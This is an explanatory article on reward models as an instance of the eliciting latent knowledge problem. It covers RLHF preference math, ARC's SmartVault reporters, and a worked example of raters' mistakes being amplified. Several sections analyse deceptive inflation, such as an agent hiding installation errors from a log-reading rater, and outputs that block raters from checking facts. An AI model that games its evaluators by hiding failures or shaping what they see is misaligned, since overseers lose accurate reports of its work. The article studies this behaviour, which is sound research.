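# Reward models as a case of the eliciting latent knowledge problem

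## Reward models and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how much a human rater would like the answer. Companies that build chatbots use these numbers as the training signal for other language models, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to train a model to truthfully report information that it has and its users lack, including when nobody can check the report. It applies to reward models because a reward model's internal state can contain the information that an answer is wrong, yet the model may still score that answer highly if the raters it learned from liked answers of that kind.

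### How a reward model is made

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its layers turn the input into activations, which are long lists of numbers, and a last layer turns the final activations into a probability for every possible next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers people had written. To make the reward model, they then removed the last layer and trained the network to output a single number instead.

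The remaining layers of the language model are called the backbone, and the new output layer is called the reward head. In the most common design, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the head is linear. It multiplies each activation at the last token of the answer by a weight and adds up the products. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used an early version of the method, started these weights at random and kept the language model underneath because a reward model has to understand language. The backbone therefore starts with whatever the language model learned from its training text, which may include facts that no rater knows.

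Reward models are trained on human comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and had them rank the answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

To turn pairs into a training signal, developers borrow a statistical model of preference from Bradley and Terry. Each answer *i* has a score r(i), and the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* depends only on the difference between the scores:

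P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the rater had picked the other answer, the loss would be 1.70, and training would push the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order.

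Only differences between scores count, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. A score has no natural zero and no threshold above which it means "correct". If 80 per cent of raters prefer the first of two answers, the loss is lowest when the first answer's score is higher by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. That target is the same whether those raters chose the answer because it was right or because it sounded right.

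Human labels are also noisy. Labelers on the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70 per cent. When the criteria conflicted, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

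Some reward models do learn from correctness. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which are trained on answers labelled right or wrong, such as answers to mathematics problems. The labels must come from a verifier or a dataset, and cases are harder when neither exists and only a person's opinion is available.

### Training a policy on the score

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. If nothing limits this process, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers, as people judge it, peaks and then falls. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, and his examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful and strings of rare tokens that happen to score well. He also reports a test by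 Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

The usual brake is a penalty for drifting away from the model that the policy started as. The policy maximises, on average over its own answers *y* to prompts *x*,

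r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the policy's probability for the answer, π_ref is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty as of 2026. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also justifies the penalty as a way to keep the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the scores have some basis in data.

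The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. Lambert derives the policy that would exactly maximise this objective. It multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of raters preferred one of two answers, and the scores differed by 1.39. If the starting model found the two answers equally likely, the preferred answer becomes four times as likely as the other with β at 1, and about a million times as likely with β at 0.1. A real training run may not reach that optimum, but it can still turn a moderate preference among raters into a near-certain habit of the policy, even when the raters preferred a mistaken answer.

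### The diamond and the camera

The ELK problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). The report builds the problem around an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict those ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video earns a good rating.

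Some sequences of actions earn a good rating because they stop the thief. Others earn one by swapping the diamond for a fake or interfering with the camera, so that the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of someone taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens. A search for good ratings does not rule out such plans, and it is likely to find them if they are easier than stopping thieves.

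In a sense, the predictor "knows" about the theft. It correctly forecast that the camera would still show a diamond after a long series of events in which someone tampered with the camera and stole the diamond, and it could hardly have done so without tracking the tampering. The network therefore contains information that the video lacks. Christiano and colleagues don't object to installing more cameras, but they think a capable enough system could find plans that defeat any given set of sensors. They would rather get the information out of the predictor than have the vault's owners enter an arms race with the system that controls it.

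### Two reporters with the same training loss

For that purpose they add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is crude enough for people to spot, and people supply the right answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

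To see how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and how they depend on one another. The two nets may have different variables. The predictor's might represent what occupies every point in space, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

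Training might produce a direct translator, a reporter that looks up what the predictor has computed about each point in space, finds the diamond, and converts its position into the human's terms. It might instead produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video, infers what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" as follows.

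| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after crude tampering that anyone can spot | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody can spot | No | Yes | Yes |

The training data consist of cases like the first three rows. Both reporters answer all of them correctly, so they have exactly the same loss, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find. If people label cases like the last row, adding those cases favors the human simulator, because the label is wrong and the human simulator reproduces it. Even a few systematic human errors in the easy cases have the same effect, because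 the human simulator copies them while the direct translator has a higher loss for contradicting them.

### The worst-case standard

ARC asks for a training method that yields an honest reporter in every case, however capable the predictor becomes and however it works internally. Its researchers test ideas in a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method might produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible, but the failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question about the world even though the predictor clearly had the information. The method must also need little more computation than training the predictor alone. Every simple remedy in the 2021 report failed on some counterexample, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution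 exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

The standard is this strict because a method that depends on people noticing when a model misleads them may work well up to roughly human ability and then fail soon after, with little warning. Many machine-learning researchers object that this sort of theory gets no good feedback from reality. Christiano and colleagues say they share much of this concern, but reply that a counterexample that can be made precise is itself a form of feedback. They also argue that, although real networks are messier than Bayes nets, it would be odd for a method to work on real networks but fail on the simpler case.

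The standard affects what experiments on actual reward models can establish. If a model's output reflects the raters' error even though its activations distinguish that error from the truth, that is a real instance of the failure, or close to one. If the output stays truthful, the experiment shows that the method worked for that model and those data, which ARC would not count as a solution. That result may still be what a developer most needs to know, since developers train particular models.

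### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Ouyang and colleagues note that assessing a model's honesty requires comparing what it says with what it believes. They saw no way to infer the beliefs of "a big black box", so they measured whether its statements were true instead. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge but list informal signs of it. "Knowledge" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

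The weakest claim is that the information can be decoded from the activations. The standard tool for testing this is a probe, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes as a linear classifier or shallow network trained on a model's activations to predict some feature, such as whether an answer is correct. A common measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the activations are correlated with the feature. It doesn't show that the network uses that correlation, and the probe may have picked up something else that varies with correctness, such as length. *Does the brain represent words?* (2018) makes a similar objection in neuroscience, that studies which decode meanings from brain scans end up applying the label "representation" to almost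 anything.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that a system be able to exploit the information an internal state carries, and that doing so contribute to its behaviour. Testing this takes an intervention. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), a language model read one text that left the first of two beakers empty and another that left the second empty. The experimenters replaced the second beaker's activations in the first text with those from the second text. The model's continuations were then consistent with both beakers being empty more often than before, though not always. ARC's informal signs include a similar condition, that some feature of the computation tracks the fact in question and that this tracking is part of why the model achieves a low loss. A good probe result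 alone does not show this. Unless a stricter sense is stated, "latent knowledge" here means information that a probe can read from the activations and that the output does not express.

A model may also be able to state what it knows. Astral Codex Ten imagines a language model that answers "seven years of bad luck" when asked what happens if you break a mirror, but calls this a superstition when asked whether it is true. Because the answer depends on the question, asking is an unreliable test. As EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains, people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the true one. A standard reward model cannot be asked at all, because its builders removed the layer that produced words. It outputs only one number, which was fitted to what raters prefer.

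## A worked example: a reward model that prefers the wrong answer

A reward model's numerical score can be treated as a reporter's reply to one fixed question, "How good is this answer?" A developer who trains a policy on the scores acts on those replies. The parts of the ELK problem then correspond to the parts of a reward model.

| ELK, in the SmartVault | Reward model |
|---|---|
| The predictor, which forecasts camera footage | The backbone, which began as a forecaster of text |
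| The reporter, which turns the predictor's internal state into answers | The reward head, which turns the backbone's activations into a score |
| Direct translator: answers track where the diamond is | The score tracks whether the answer is correct |
| Human simulator: answers track what a viewer would believe | The score tracks whether a rater would like the answer |
| A theft that nobody can spot on the video | An error that raters don't catch |

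Christiano and colleagues write that the problem statement applies almost word for word to any system trained by gradient descent that has acquired knowledge that helps it reach a low loss. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023) uses the phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" differently. It builds reward models from truth probes, so the knowledge belongs to an ordinary language model rather than one trained on ratings.

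The correspondence holds only if the activations contain the information that either kind of reporter would need. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two linear probes on a language model's activations, one trained to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The second was often more than 90 per cent accurate, and the two signals diverged. A reward model compresses its activations into a single score, as *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) puts it, and the labels largely determine how much of this information survives.

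### Plain and polished answers

In this hypothetical example, every prompt has two answers, a plain one that is correct and a polished one that is wrong. A user might ask when two countries signed a minor treaty. The plain answer gives the right year in half a sentence, and the polished one gives the wrong year with a paragraph of confident background. Suppose the reward model's backbone encodes correctness perfectly, so a probe on its activations could tell the two answers apart every time.

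A rater checks the facts with probability q, and a rater who checks always chooses the correct answer. A rater who doesn't check goes by impression and chooses the correct answer only 20 per cent of the time. So

P(correct answer wins) = q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.8q

At q = 0.3, raters check 30 of every 100 comparisons, and the correct answer wins all of them. It also wins 14 of the 70 they don't check, for a total of 44. The loss from the previous section is lowest when the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's equals the log odds, ln(0.44/0.56), or −0.24. The best-fitting reward model therefore scores the wrong answer higher, even though its backbone distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones without error.

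The preference for the wrong answer is not a failure of training, because it lowers the loss. With a difference of −0.24, the average loss per comparison is 0.686. It would be 0.693 if the head gave both answers the same score, and 0.873 if it scored the correct answer a full point higher. Gradient descent therefore pushes the model slightly away from the direct translator.

In that respect the example is worse than the main case in ARC's report, where the two reporters had the same loss. Christiano and colleagues left mistaken labels to an appendix, partly because they saw several promising ways to reduce them. They suggest that if 10,000 data points were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. In the example, 56 per cent of the labels favor the wrong answer, so the loss alone determines which reporter training selects.

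### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a policy starts at even odds between the two answers and we train it to the exact optimum, where each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(score/β). With β at 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer are (0.56/0.44)^10, or about 11 to one, so the policy gives the wrong answer about 92 per cent of the time.

| Checking rate q | Correct answer wins | Score of correct minus wrong | Correct answers after training, β = 0.1 |
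|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 | about one in a million |
| 30% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 35% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 52% | +0.08 | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |

The break-even checking rate is 37.5 per cent, where 0.2 + 0.8q equals one half. Near that point, a small change in how often raters check has a large effect on the policy. Raising the rate from 35 to 40 per cent takes the policy from mostly wrong to mostly right. The break-even rate depends on how persuasive the polish is. It falls to about 17 per cent if raters who don't check choose the correct answer 40 per cent of the time, and rises to 50 per cent if they never choose it. If one check in ten leads the rater to the wrong answer, the break-even rate in the original example rises to about 43 per cent.

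The top row of the table shows the simplest form of tampering. Suppose the policy can write a version of the wrong answer that the rater cannot check, perhaps because it cites a document the rater cannot open. Then q is zero for that answer, and it beats the correct one 80 per cent of the time. This is the same preference that grew to odds of 4^10, about a million to one, in the previous section. The new version wins only because it changes what evidence reaches the rater, since the answer itself is no better.

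Such an output can be rare at the start. Suppose the policy begins by producing it once in a thousand answers, and splits the rest evenly between the correct answer and the wrong answer that raters check 30 per cent of the time. At the optimum, the output that prevents checking makes up more than 99 per cent of the answers. If it begins at one in a million, it ends at about 15 per cent. A real training run can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples, so a very rare one may never become common. The reward model must also have learned, or generalized, that answers of this kind win comparisons.

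This example uses a single number, q, to represent everything that separates a rater from the facts. Formal models of raters who see only part of the evidence describe that separation in more detail, but researchers can already test the simple version's predictions.

### Predictions about gaps, labels and optimisation

The gap between the probe and the score should be widest where raters cannot check the answers. Suppose raters check 90 per cent of comparisons on one topic and 10 per cent on a second, and the correct answer wins 92 per cent of the time on the first and 28 per cent on the second. If the backbone represents the topic, the best-fitting score puts the correct answer 2.44 points ahead on the first topic and 0.94 points behind on the second. The score therefore picks the correct answer in every pair on the first topic and in none on the second, while a perfect probe picks it in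 every pair on both.

A developer could easily miss this, because measuring the gap requires questions with known answers, and raters could have checked many of those too. A better test uses facts that the researchers know but the raters lacked the time or expertise to verify.

The result also depends on the choice of pairs. Suppose both answers are equally polished and a rater who doesn't check picks one at random. At q = 0.3, the correct answer then wins 65 per cent of comparisons, and its score is 0.62 points higher. So the reward model uses its information about correctness, and a test on equally polished pairs would find no gap. The wrong answer wins in the original pairs because polish outweighs correctness. The score would contain no information about correctness only if q were 0.

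More labels from the same raters should not help. In the original example, 300 comparisons give an estimate of 44 per cent with a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, and 30,000 reduce the error to about 0.3. The estimate converges on 44 per cent because that is how often these raters prefer the correct answer. Majority voting makes the labels less accurate, because if three raters judge each pair independently, the majority prefers the correct answer only 41 per cent of the time. Raising q would help, through more time per comparison, better-informed raters or tools for checking.

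A comment under the forum post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* disputes the idea that only a reward that judges honesty perfectly can produce an honest reporter, and suggests that rewards which are usually correct might be enough. In this example, they would be enough if the head could not distinguish the two topics. With equal numbers of comparisons on each topic, the labels are right 60 per cent of the time overall, so such a head would score the correct answer 0.41 points higher everywhere, and the optimised policy would be right about 98 per cent of the time on both topics. A head that can distinguish the topics lowers its average loss from 0.67 to 0.44 by treating them differently, and it then ranks the wrong answers higher on the second topic.

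The comment is therefore right that labels need not be perfect. The outcome depends on whether the head can predict from the activations where raters go wrong. A pretrained language model almost certainly represents something as coarse as a question's topic, so I expect the less favorable case whenever errors follow topics, unless the training set is too small for the head to learn the pattern.

Optimisation will probably concentrate on errors that raters don't check and on outputs that prevent checking. On the second topic, the trained policy favours the wrong answer by more than 12,000 to one. It also becomes almost perfectly accurate on the first topic, so its average accuracy barely changes. The same raters would still see an improvement on both topics, so tests that rely on them would not reveal the problem. If they split evenly whenever the two policies give the same answer, they would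 prefer the trained policy's answers to the original's about 71 per cent of the time on the first topic and 61 per cent on the second.

### The rival explanation is ignorance

So far, the example has assumed that the backbone computes which answer is correct. Suppose instead that it detects only polish. On the original pairs of plain correct and polished wrong answers, the best-fitting score difference is still −0.24, and the trained policy is still wrong 92 per cent of the time. The scores on those pairs are identical under both explanations, but the remedies differ. If the backbone computes correctness, the reward model might only need a different readout; otherwise, it needs a better backbone or outside information.

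To tell the explanations apart, a researcher trains a linear probe on the reward model's activations for answers known to be right or wrong, then compares how well the probe and the reward score rank the same new pairs. If the probe ranks them well and the score doesn't, the model had the information but its score didn't reflect it. If both do badly, the model more likely lacked the information, although a more complex probe might still find something the linear one missed.

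*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which a scoring function puts the correct answer higher. Knowledge is hidden when a function of the model's internal activations achieves a clearly higher share than any function of its output probabilities. The study tested three language models on about 1,700 factual questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. A probe of the activations achieved a share that was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best function of the output probabilities. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

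These were not reward models, but the measure suits reward models because it compares answers to the same question. Training a reward model determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so an AUROC that pools answers from many prompts could make arbitrary offsets between prompts look like missing knowledge.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how easily such a gap can be overstated. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, though half were invalid, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's own output values for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887, so the model had ranked the conclusions well but set its threshold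 in the wrong place. Access to the activations added only 0.076, and only 0.008 in an 8B model from the same family. A reward model's scores are used to rank answers, so a misplaced threshold would do no harm, and the fair comparison is between the probe's ranking and the score's ranking.

The worked example is flawed as a test because its correct answers are always plain, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting plain writing. The test pairs need to vary style and correctness independently. Villuri and colleagues did something similar with a maze task, in which the model reads a series of moves and judges a proposed final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On long paths the probe scored 0.58 and the model's output 0.54, which the team interpreted as the model not knowing the answer. On short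 paths the scores were 0.70 and 0.59. The researchers also found that when models write free-form answers, ten features of the visible text can match or beat probes on hidden activations.

A larger gap remains after such controls in a setting close to the example. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied decision models, which choose an agent's next action from a fixed list. The models read a log of the agent's past actions and a description of the current screen. In the Android phone test cases, the log always claimed that the last step had succeeded, but the screen sometimes showed that it had failed. The outputs of three open models separated success from failure with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, while probes reached 0.74 to 0.79 on apps not in their training data. On a wider set of phone test cases, a text-only classifier reached 0.59 and the probes reached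 0.77 to 0.80. A confident claim outweighed contrary evidence that the model had represented, much as polish outweighs correctness in the example.

To see how the network uses the evidence, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also copied activations from one version of a case into another and measured the effect on the decision. In a 32-layer model, copying the activations at layer 24 restored 60 per cent of the screen's effect on phones but only 25 per cent of the claim's. Copying them at layer 30 restored 62 per cent of the claim's effect, so the claim influenced the decision later in the network than the screen did. This doesn't show that training on preferences would have the same effect, because the underlying language model already responded more to claims than to screens before anyone trained it to make decisions.

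They then fine-tuned one model on true labels. On unseen phone apps, it wrongly declared the task complete after 47 per cent of the failed steps, down from 91 per cent. In two other domains it did no better than before. Training on correct labels can thus make a model's output depend on the evidence, but here it did so only in the domain the labels came from. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so improved output doesn't by itself prove that the original model had the knowledge.

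Real backbones don't have the perfect knowledge assumed in the example. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguished correct from incorrect mathematical reasoning with about 80 per cent accuracy. A reward model built on such a backbone would probably make some mistakes because the backbone lacks the relevant knowledge, and others because the reward model fails to use knowledge the backbone has. A researcher would have to estimate how many mistakes come from each cause.

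### Where the correspondence fails

The reward head's task is to predict preferences, so it succeeds when its score reproduces the raters' mistakes. ARC's reporter, by contrast, receives factual questions and fails at its task if it gives a false answer. The SmartVault also has a model that learns to predict people's ratings of the videos, and in this respect a reward model is more like that component than like the reporter. It would therefore be misleading to call a high score for a wrong answer a lie. The failure is in the larger procedure, in which developers use predicted approval as a measure of quality.

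The backbone is also less stable than ARC's predictor. The predictor must keep tracking the theft to forecast the footage. A reward model's backbone no longer has to forecast text, and developers usually fine-tune it on the ratings along with the head. Knowing whether an answer is correct then lowers the loss only to the extent that raters check correctness. Where they never check, nothing in the training preserves this knowledge, and the model may lose it. The widest gaps should therefore appear where the model is most likely to have lost the knowledge. ARC's stricter sign of knowledge, that it helps the model reach a low loss, is also missing there.

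Comparing probes on the backbone before and after reward training would show how much knowledge of correctness it had lost. *Right Makes Might* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues constrained a reward model's hidden activations during training to prevent over-optimisation, and that the model generalised better as a result. This is some indirect evidence that changes to the backbone matter, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward training erases knowledge of correctness.

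Policy training introduces another difference from the SmartVault, where every plan passes through the predictor, which must compute the plan's effect on the camera. A policy is a separate network that may be more capable than the reward model and keeps changing while the reward head stays fixed, so it can produce errors that the reward model's backbone doesn't represent at all. A probe might then find a large gap on the policy's early answers and none on its later ones, because the backbone represents errors in the early answers that the reward doesn't reflect, but doesn't represent the errors in the later ones. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement on the policy's current answers, with new correctness labels.

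Lastly, a reward model's score has to reflect values as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues set aside the complexity of human values and consider only questions with an unambiguous answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A reward model cannot be restricted in this way, because it must also rank correct answers that differ in clarity or tact, and score accurate answers to requests that the assistant should have refused. Some preference for polish is legitimate, since readers benefit from clear writing. The example avoided this difficulty by assuming that the correct answer was always better. Even if a head measured correctness perfectly, developers would still have to decide how much an error should count against an answer that is better in other ways.

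## Raters who see only part of the evidence

The worked example used one number, the checking rate, to represent everything that keeps a rater from knowing the facts. In practice, raters often miss facts for a specific reason. A rater may read a log but not the commands that produced it, or a summary but not the documents behind it. A policy whose actions affect the log or the summary can then influence its own rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models this situation formally and analyzes what RLHF teaches a policy under these conditions.

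### How a partial view becomes a reward

In their model, an agent's work is a trajectory *s*, a sequence of world states, and its true value is the return G(s), the sum of those states' rewards. The rater sees only an observation o(s) and forms a belief B(s′ | o), a probability for each trajectory s′ that might have occurred. The rater then chooses between observations according to the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula, favoring the one with the higher expected return under that belief.

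A developer who assumes that the rater saw everything, and fits an ordinary reward model to these choices, does not recover G. Up to a constant, the result is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

G_obs is how good a trajectory looks to the rater. Two trajectories with the same observation get the same G_obs, even if their true returns differ. In ELK terms, G_obs is what a human simulator would report. If J is a policy's average true return and J_obs is its average G_obs, then training maximises J_obs instead of J.

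The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues average both over a policy's trajectories and define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the one with the highest true return:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher J_obs.
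- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and a lower J.

An inflating policy looks better because the rater overestimates it more. An overjustifying policy gives up real value to keep the rater from underrating it, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

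Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and training selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of the two failures. This follows because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the selected one raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference must grow, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound, showing that the rater's error in the policy's favour must grow by at least as much as the true return falls.

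### Hiding an error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The agent can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it while redirecting error messages to /dev/null, where the system discards them. A successful installation shows up in the log either way. A hidden failure loses one extra point, because the user would want to know about it.

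If the log goes silent after the drivers, the rater believes with probability *h* that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it stopped. With *h* at 0.5, the rater values a silent log at −2, halfway between the −5 of a hidden failure and the 1 of stopping. A visible failure gets its true value of −4. Each failure that the agent hides therefore looks 2 points better than one it reports. The paper's formulas give these averages for two settings:

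| Policy | CUDA works 50% of the time, h = 0.5: true return | Rater's estimate | CUDA works 10% of the time, h = 0.9: true return | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, logging normally is best, but training selects hiding errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the agent's performance by 1.5 points on average. When the installation rarely succeeds, the agent should stop, but the suspicious rater takes an empty log as a probable cover-up. Training then selects overjustification, in which the agent attempts the installation, openly fails nine times in ten, and loses 3.5 points, because an open failure looks better to the rater than an empty log.

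The rater discourages hiding only if *h*, their probability that silence means a hidden failure, is above 5/6. A rater who is 80 per cent sure still teaches the agent to hide. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated rater's choices in this environment, and the learned behaviour switched where the formula predicts. Each reward model was a list of rewards, one per state, so the agreement confirms the algebra but is little evidence about language models.

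The rater also doesn't become more suspicious as the agent learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would give correct feedback on average, even without observing anything. If a policy always hides its errors, silence in the log after the drivers always means failure, so *h* should be 1. But a reward model fitted to older comparisons still uses the old value of *h*. New comparisons would correct it only if the raters found out about the hiding, and they see only the log.

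### When the designer knows what raters believed

Part of the trouble is that the developer fits the wrong model of the rater. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a developer who knew B exactly and had unlimited data could learn from the comparisons. This developer would learn the rater's expected return for every observation, up to a constant. Some changes to G average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation, so they don't affect the rater's choices, and no amount of data can rule them out. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of such changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The developer can recover the true returns, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero.

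In the CUDA example the ambiguity is not zero, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent redirected its errors. The true reward for success is 10 points either way. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, a reward of 20 for success with redirected errors and 0 for success with normal logging fits every comparison as well as the true reward does. If CUDA works half the time, an agent trained on that reward would average 8 points from hiding errors and −1.5 from normal logging. It would learn to hide errors even though the designer's model of the rater was correct.

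In a second example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy (a numerical library), and no ambiguity remains. A successful NumPy installation is silent by default, so it looks the same to the rater as stopping after Python. But a return is a sum of state rewards, and the states involved in stopping also occur in trajectories that the rater can identify. Those trajectories determine the value of stopping, which in turn determines the value of a silent success.

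Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training in four settings of the two examples. It found the best policy in three of them, while standard training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory left ambiguity in that setting. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered returns.

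An ordinary reward model lacks the additive structure that made the NumPy case work. It gives one number to a whole answer, and that number need not be a sum of parts that recur in other answers. If raters can't tell two answers apart, their comparisons determine only an average of the two answers' values, weighted by the raters' beliefs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead describes behaviour by its features, the properties people care about, and separates the features the behaviour has from those the rater believes it has. If values are weights on features, the rater's choices depend on the weights applied to the believed features, while the true return applies the same weights to the actual features.

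Suppose raters compare programs that earn 2 points for working and lose 3 for having a security hole. The raters notice holes in the main file but miss those in imported code. Shown two working programs, one with a visible hole, they prefer the one without it about 95 per cent of the time, so the 3-point penalty can be inferred from their choices. Shown a working program with a hidden hole and a safe program that doesn't work, they choose the unsafe one 88 per cent of the time. A standard reward model learns to score the unsafe program 2 points higher. A designer who knows that the raters believed it was safe would attribute the 2 points to its working, subtract 3 for the hole, and score it one point lower than the safe program.

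This correction works only because raters noticed some of the holes. If they had noticed none, the believed value of that feature would always have been zero, and any penalty for holes would have fitted the data. In general, the comparisons determine the true difference between two answers if the real difference in their features is a linear combination of differences that raters believed they saw somewhere in the data. Raters can therefore miss a fault in one answer as long as they recognise the same kind of fault in others.

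The designer doesn't need the exact features either. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the designer's model only needs to "cover" the true one, meaning that a single linear map turns the model's features into the real ones and its believed features into the rater's actual beliefs. Ordinary RLHF fails this condition whenever raters are mistaken, because it uses the same features as both the real and the believed ones, so it infers G_obs. The paper tentatively proposes taking the features and beliefs from the internal representations of large pretrained models adapted to imitate evaluators.

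### What belief modelling would require of a reward model

Preference datasets would first need a record of what each rater saw, including which files were open, which sources loaded, and how much time was left. The developer would then need a model of what raters concluded from what they saw. Asking raters a question such as "Do you think the program has a security hole?" with each comparison would give direct evidence of a belief that their choice alone leaves uncertain.

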